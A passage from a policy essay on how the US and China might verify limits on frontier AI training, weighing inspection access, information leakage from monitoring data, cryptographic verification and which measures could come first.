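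An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough for the verifier and tolerable to the state under inspection. If a verifier needs to enter a building to be confident, and its rival can tolerate nothing closer than a satellite, no such level exists. Both governments might prefer mutual restraint and still fail to agree. The problem is worst when states can't learn enough from outside and inspectors must enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side.

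How often this happens depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, and by how closely military uses are integrated with civilian industry. Missiles in fixed silos are large and easy to recognize, so a satellite can count them. In biotechnology, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may be near commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

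The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. The technology made an agreement on inspections harder to reach, but Daley cautions that disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls also contributed.

A large AI data centre is easy to see, like a missile silo, but has many uses, like a fermenter. The same chips may train a permitted model in the morning, serve customers in the afternoon and analyse intelligence overnight. A verifier can confirm from outside that the site exists, but to confirm that no prohibited training is happening there, it may ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. Daley points out that the answers could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security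 work.

### What frequent reports give away

A verifier that wants early warning needs frequent data, which reveal more than infrequent data would. Suppose a cluster is carrying out a permitted 29-day run, and its operator reports how much computing it has done.

| Reports | Longest wait for data | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 29 days | The size of the run |
| Weekly | 7 days | Roughly when it started, and whether it slowed down |
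| Daily | 1 day | Restarts, long failures and the gaps between runs |
| Hourly | 1 hour | How often equipment fails, how quickly staff repair it and how much capacity is spare |

In the earlier example of a 20-day response, daily data saved six days compared with weekly data, but it would also reveal much more about every permitted run.

A rival can learn more by combining the reports with other information. Daley lists power use, satellite images, hiring, scientific publications and chip deliveries. For example, if a laboratory hires specialists in a new type of model and its cluster is idle for the next two weeks, a rival might guess that it is changing its methods. Governments can also keep old reports and study them again with better AI, so a state deciding what to reveal has to consider what a rival could infer from the data years later.

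Commitments can leak information too. If a hash arrives whenever the operator saves a checkpoint, the timing reveals the operator's schedule, and a missing hash may reveal a breakdown. The operator could avoid this by sending one hash at noon every day, using random data when there was no new checkpoint. An auditor who later opened a record would see whether it held a checkpoint or random data, so the audit would need to take place somewhere private.

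### Separating the compliance signal

Daley wants monitoring to have a property he calls filterability. The parties should be able to separate whether the operator complied from everything else the monitoring could reveal, and the operator should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He argues that a promise from inspectors to ignore whatever else they see would not be enough.

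Reporting one yes-or-no verdict a day reveals much less than reporting a daily FLOP count. The verdicts add up to 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes, and if every one is "compliant", a rival learns almost nothing beyond that. Daily FLOP counts would let the rival reconstruct the laboratory's activity over the year.

Yes-or-no answers protect secrets only if the parties fix the question in advance. Suppose a verifier can repeatedly ask whether a run used less computation than a threshold it chooses. It starts with a range from zero to 10²⁷ FLOP and asks about the midpoint each time. Every answer halves the range, so after ten questions the verifier knows the size of the run to within about 10²⁴ FLOP. Daley therefore wants the technical body to test what its tools reveal when someone uses them repeatedly and combines the results with other data. He would also limit how long the body could keep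 the data.

False alarms can also leak secrets, because even a faulty chip can trigger an inquiry that brings in inspectors. A system that normally reveals only a verdict can therefore still reveal a great deal over a year, unless false alarms are rare and the steps that follow an alarm are private too.

There is some evidence that separation works in practice. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He considers the method useful but still calls it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

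*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any organisation revealing its data to the others. This protects the verifier as well as the prover, because a test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer who saw the questions beforehand could also train the model to pass.

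Harack thinks this approach could work at scale now for commercial models. But it relies on technologies such as confidential computing, which companies designed for business customers, and he warns against assuming that it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests checking committed records in a very secure data centre that both sides oversee, much like Cankaya's audit room.

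*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by the Chinese scholar Dong on the website of a security centre at Tsinghua University, similarly argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of many narrow claims, but proving claims about the training of a frontier model is still only a prospect, because nobody has yet built the sampled proofs that might make it affordable.

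Even perfect separation would cover only the information that passes through the monitoring system. A rival's satellites and spies would still collect what they could. The parties can therefore promise that inspections won't add much to what those sources provide, but not that a state's secrets will be safe.

### How much verification is enough

No monitoring system can rule out every violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification shows that they settle this politically, as they did in the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections. According to Daley's account of her work, technical evidence still limits which positions are reasonable. Instruments have known detection limits, and experts can estimate the cost of cheating.

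They can also exploit uncertainty. A state could in theory weaken the seismic signal of an underground nuclear test by exploding the device in a very large cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on the local rock, whether anyone could dig such a cavity unnoticed and what other traces the explosion would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, and supporters emphasised how difficult the scheme would be, but neither side could derive its standard from the physics alone.

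Training spread across many small sites could play the same role in an argument over AI. It is technically possible, but nobody knows how well a state could do it in secret at the scale of a frontier model. Harack and colleagues make their pessimistic assumption so that their designs will still work in the worst case, but an opponent of an agreement could present it as fact. Daley expects some demands for better detection to expose real flaws and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

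He suggests settling some of these arguments before governments take firm positions. Agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would test candidate systems against cheating methods agreed on beforehand. They would disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel trusted by both sides could handle the sensitive tests, keeping the methods secret and releasing the conclusions.

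The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. A similar panel for AI would have to work much faster, in short rounds that could begin as unofficial exercises. The two governments would have to trust the panel for its results to settle anything.

### Whether better tools make agreement easier

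Daley's main claim is that these problems reinforce one another:

1. A government worries that monitoring data will reveal its secrets, so it supplies less.
2. With less data, its rival is less sure that it is complying.
3. Officials and legislators whose support the rival needs cite this doubt and ask for a higher standard of proof.
4. A higher standard requires more access, which makes the original worry worse.

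Better AI could leave a verifier and the state it monitors further from agreement. A verifier with better software needs less data to detect a violation, but it can also extract more secrets from whatever data it gets. The state then has to assume that the verifier will extract as much as it can, and may offer less data than before.

Harack and colleagues are much more hopeful. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but both sides can read a program line by line to confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the check requires. New tools could allow more verification with less intrusion. The researchers point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways to verify missiles gave negotiators more options and helped make the INF Treaty possible.

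Daley and Harack are probably both right, but about different kinds of monitoring. If raw measurements go to a rival's analysts, better AI makes the measurements more revealing, as Daley fears. If an approved program analyses them inside the prover's building and releases only a verdict, better tools can improve detection without exposing more information, as Harack hopes. A verifier should therefore prefer the second arrangement where possible, even if it takes longer to build.

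But that arrangement requires the prover to connect its chips to the program, and a violator won't connect chips it is hiding. Finding undeclared sites still depends on satellites, informants and intelligence, which collect far more information than whether a state complied. Better private monitoring of declared sites could increase suspicion of hidden ones, because a state that wants to cheat would have more reason to cheat elsewhere.

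Governments could instead give up much of the secrecy. *Plan A* would make AI research public, so that outsiders could judge how safe it is and laboratories would have fewer methods left to hide. The cost is that secret projects could read the research too. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* gives rough estimates for three levels of openness:

| Arrangement | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world | Progress that secret projects could use |
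|---|---|---|
| Nearly all training code and methods public | 90% | 38% |
| Isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 40% | 24% |
| Isolated auditors send only an occasional yes or no | 0% | 7% |

The author's preference for openness depends on secret projects staying small or being easy to find. If a verifier could account for only 95 per cent of the world's chips, publishing the methods would help whoever controlled the other 5 per cent. A government that can't find hidden chips therefore has a stronger case for keeping its research secret, and that secrecy makes its declared sites harder to inspect.

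### What could come first

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers considered what the US and China might do together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, begins with past cooperation and then examines how broad aims for AI could become specific claims that someone can check. For instance, "develop AI safely" is too broad to verify, but it could be replaced with a verifiable claim such as "this cluster trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP in March."

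Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these rely respectively on people with access to a developer's work, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring built into chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues treat the three approaches as complementary. They say that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing and discussions with officials and industry. They stop well short of calling a monitored limit on training feasible today.

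Estimates from other researchers suggest which measures could come first:

| Measure | When it could be ready | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues | Depends on people's loyalty |
| Inspectors counting chips | Immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart | Needs access to every site |
| Private checks on commercial models | Now, according to Harack | Might not withstand a powerful state |
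| Checks on exported chips' location, users and use | About a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Covers exported chips |
| Monitoring devices inside data centres | One to two years in Astral Codex Ten's account of *Plan A*, or a few years according to Harack and colleagues | Much of the equipment is new, and it can't detect undeclared chips |

The measures that will be ready soonest would mostly help establish where the chips are and who is using them. Only the devices in the last row would give reliable early warning of a prohibited run at a declared site. Governments could sensibly start by counting chips, since every later measure depends on that count and chips become harder to trace as they change hands.

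The two governments can discuss this in the AI talks their presidents agreed to at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The American think tank IFP has advised Washington to use those talks to prepare verification measures with China and to keep track of where American chips are sold. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware and military uses leaves such talks vulnerable to disputes about access and verification. Joint tests on equipment that neither side considers secret would be easier to start with than a visit to either country's best laboratory.
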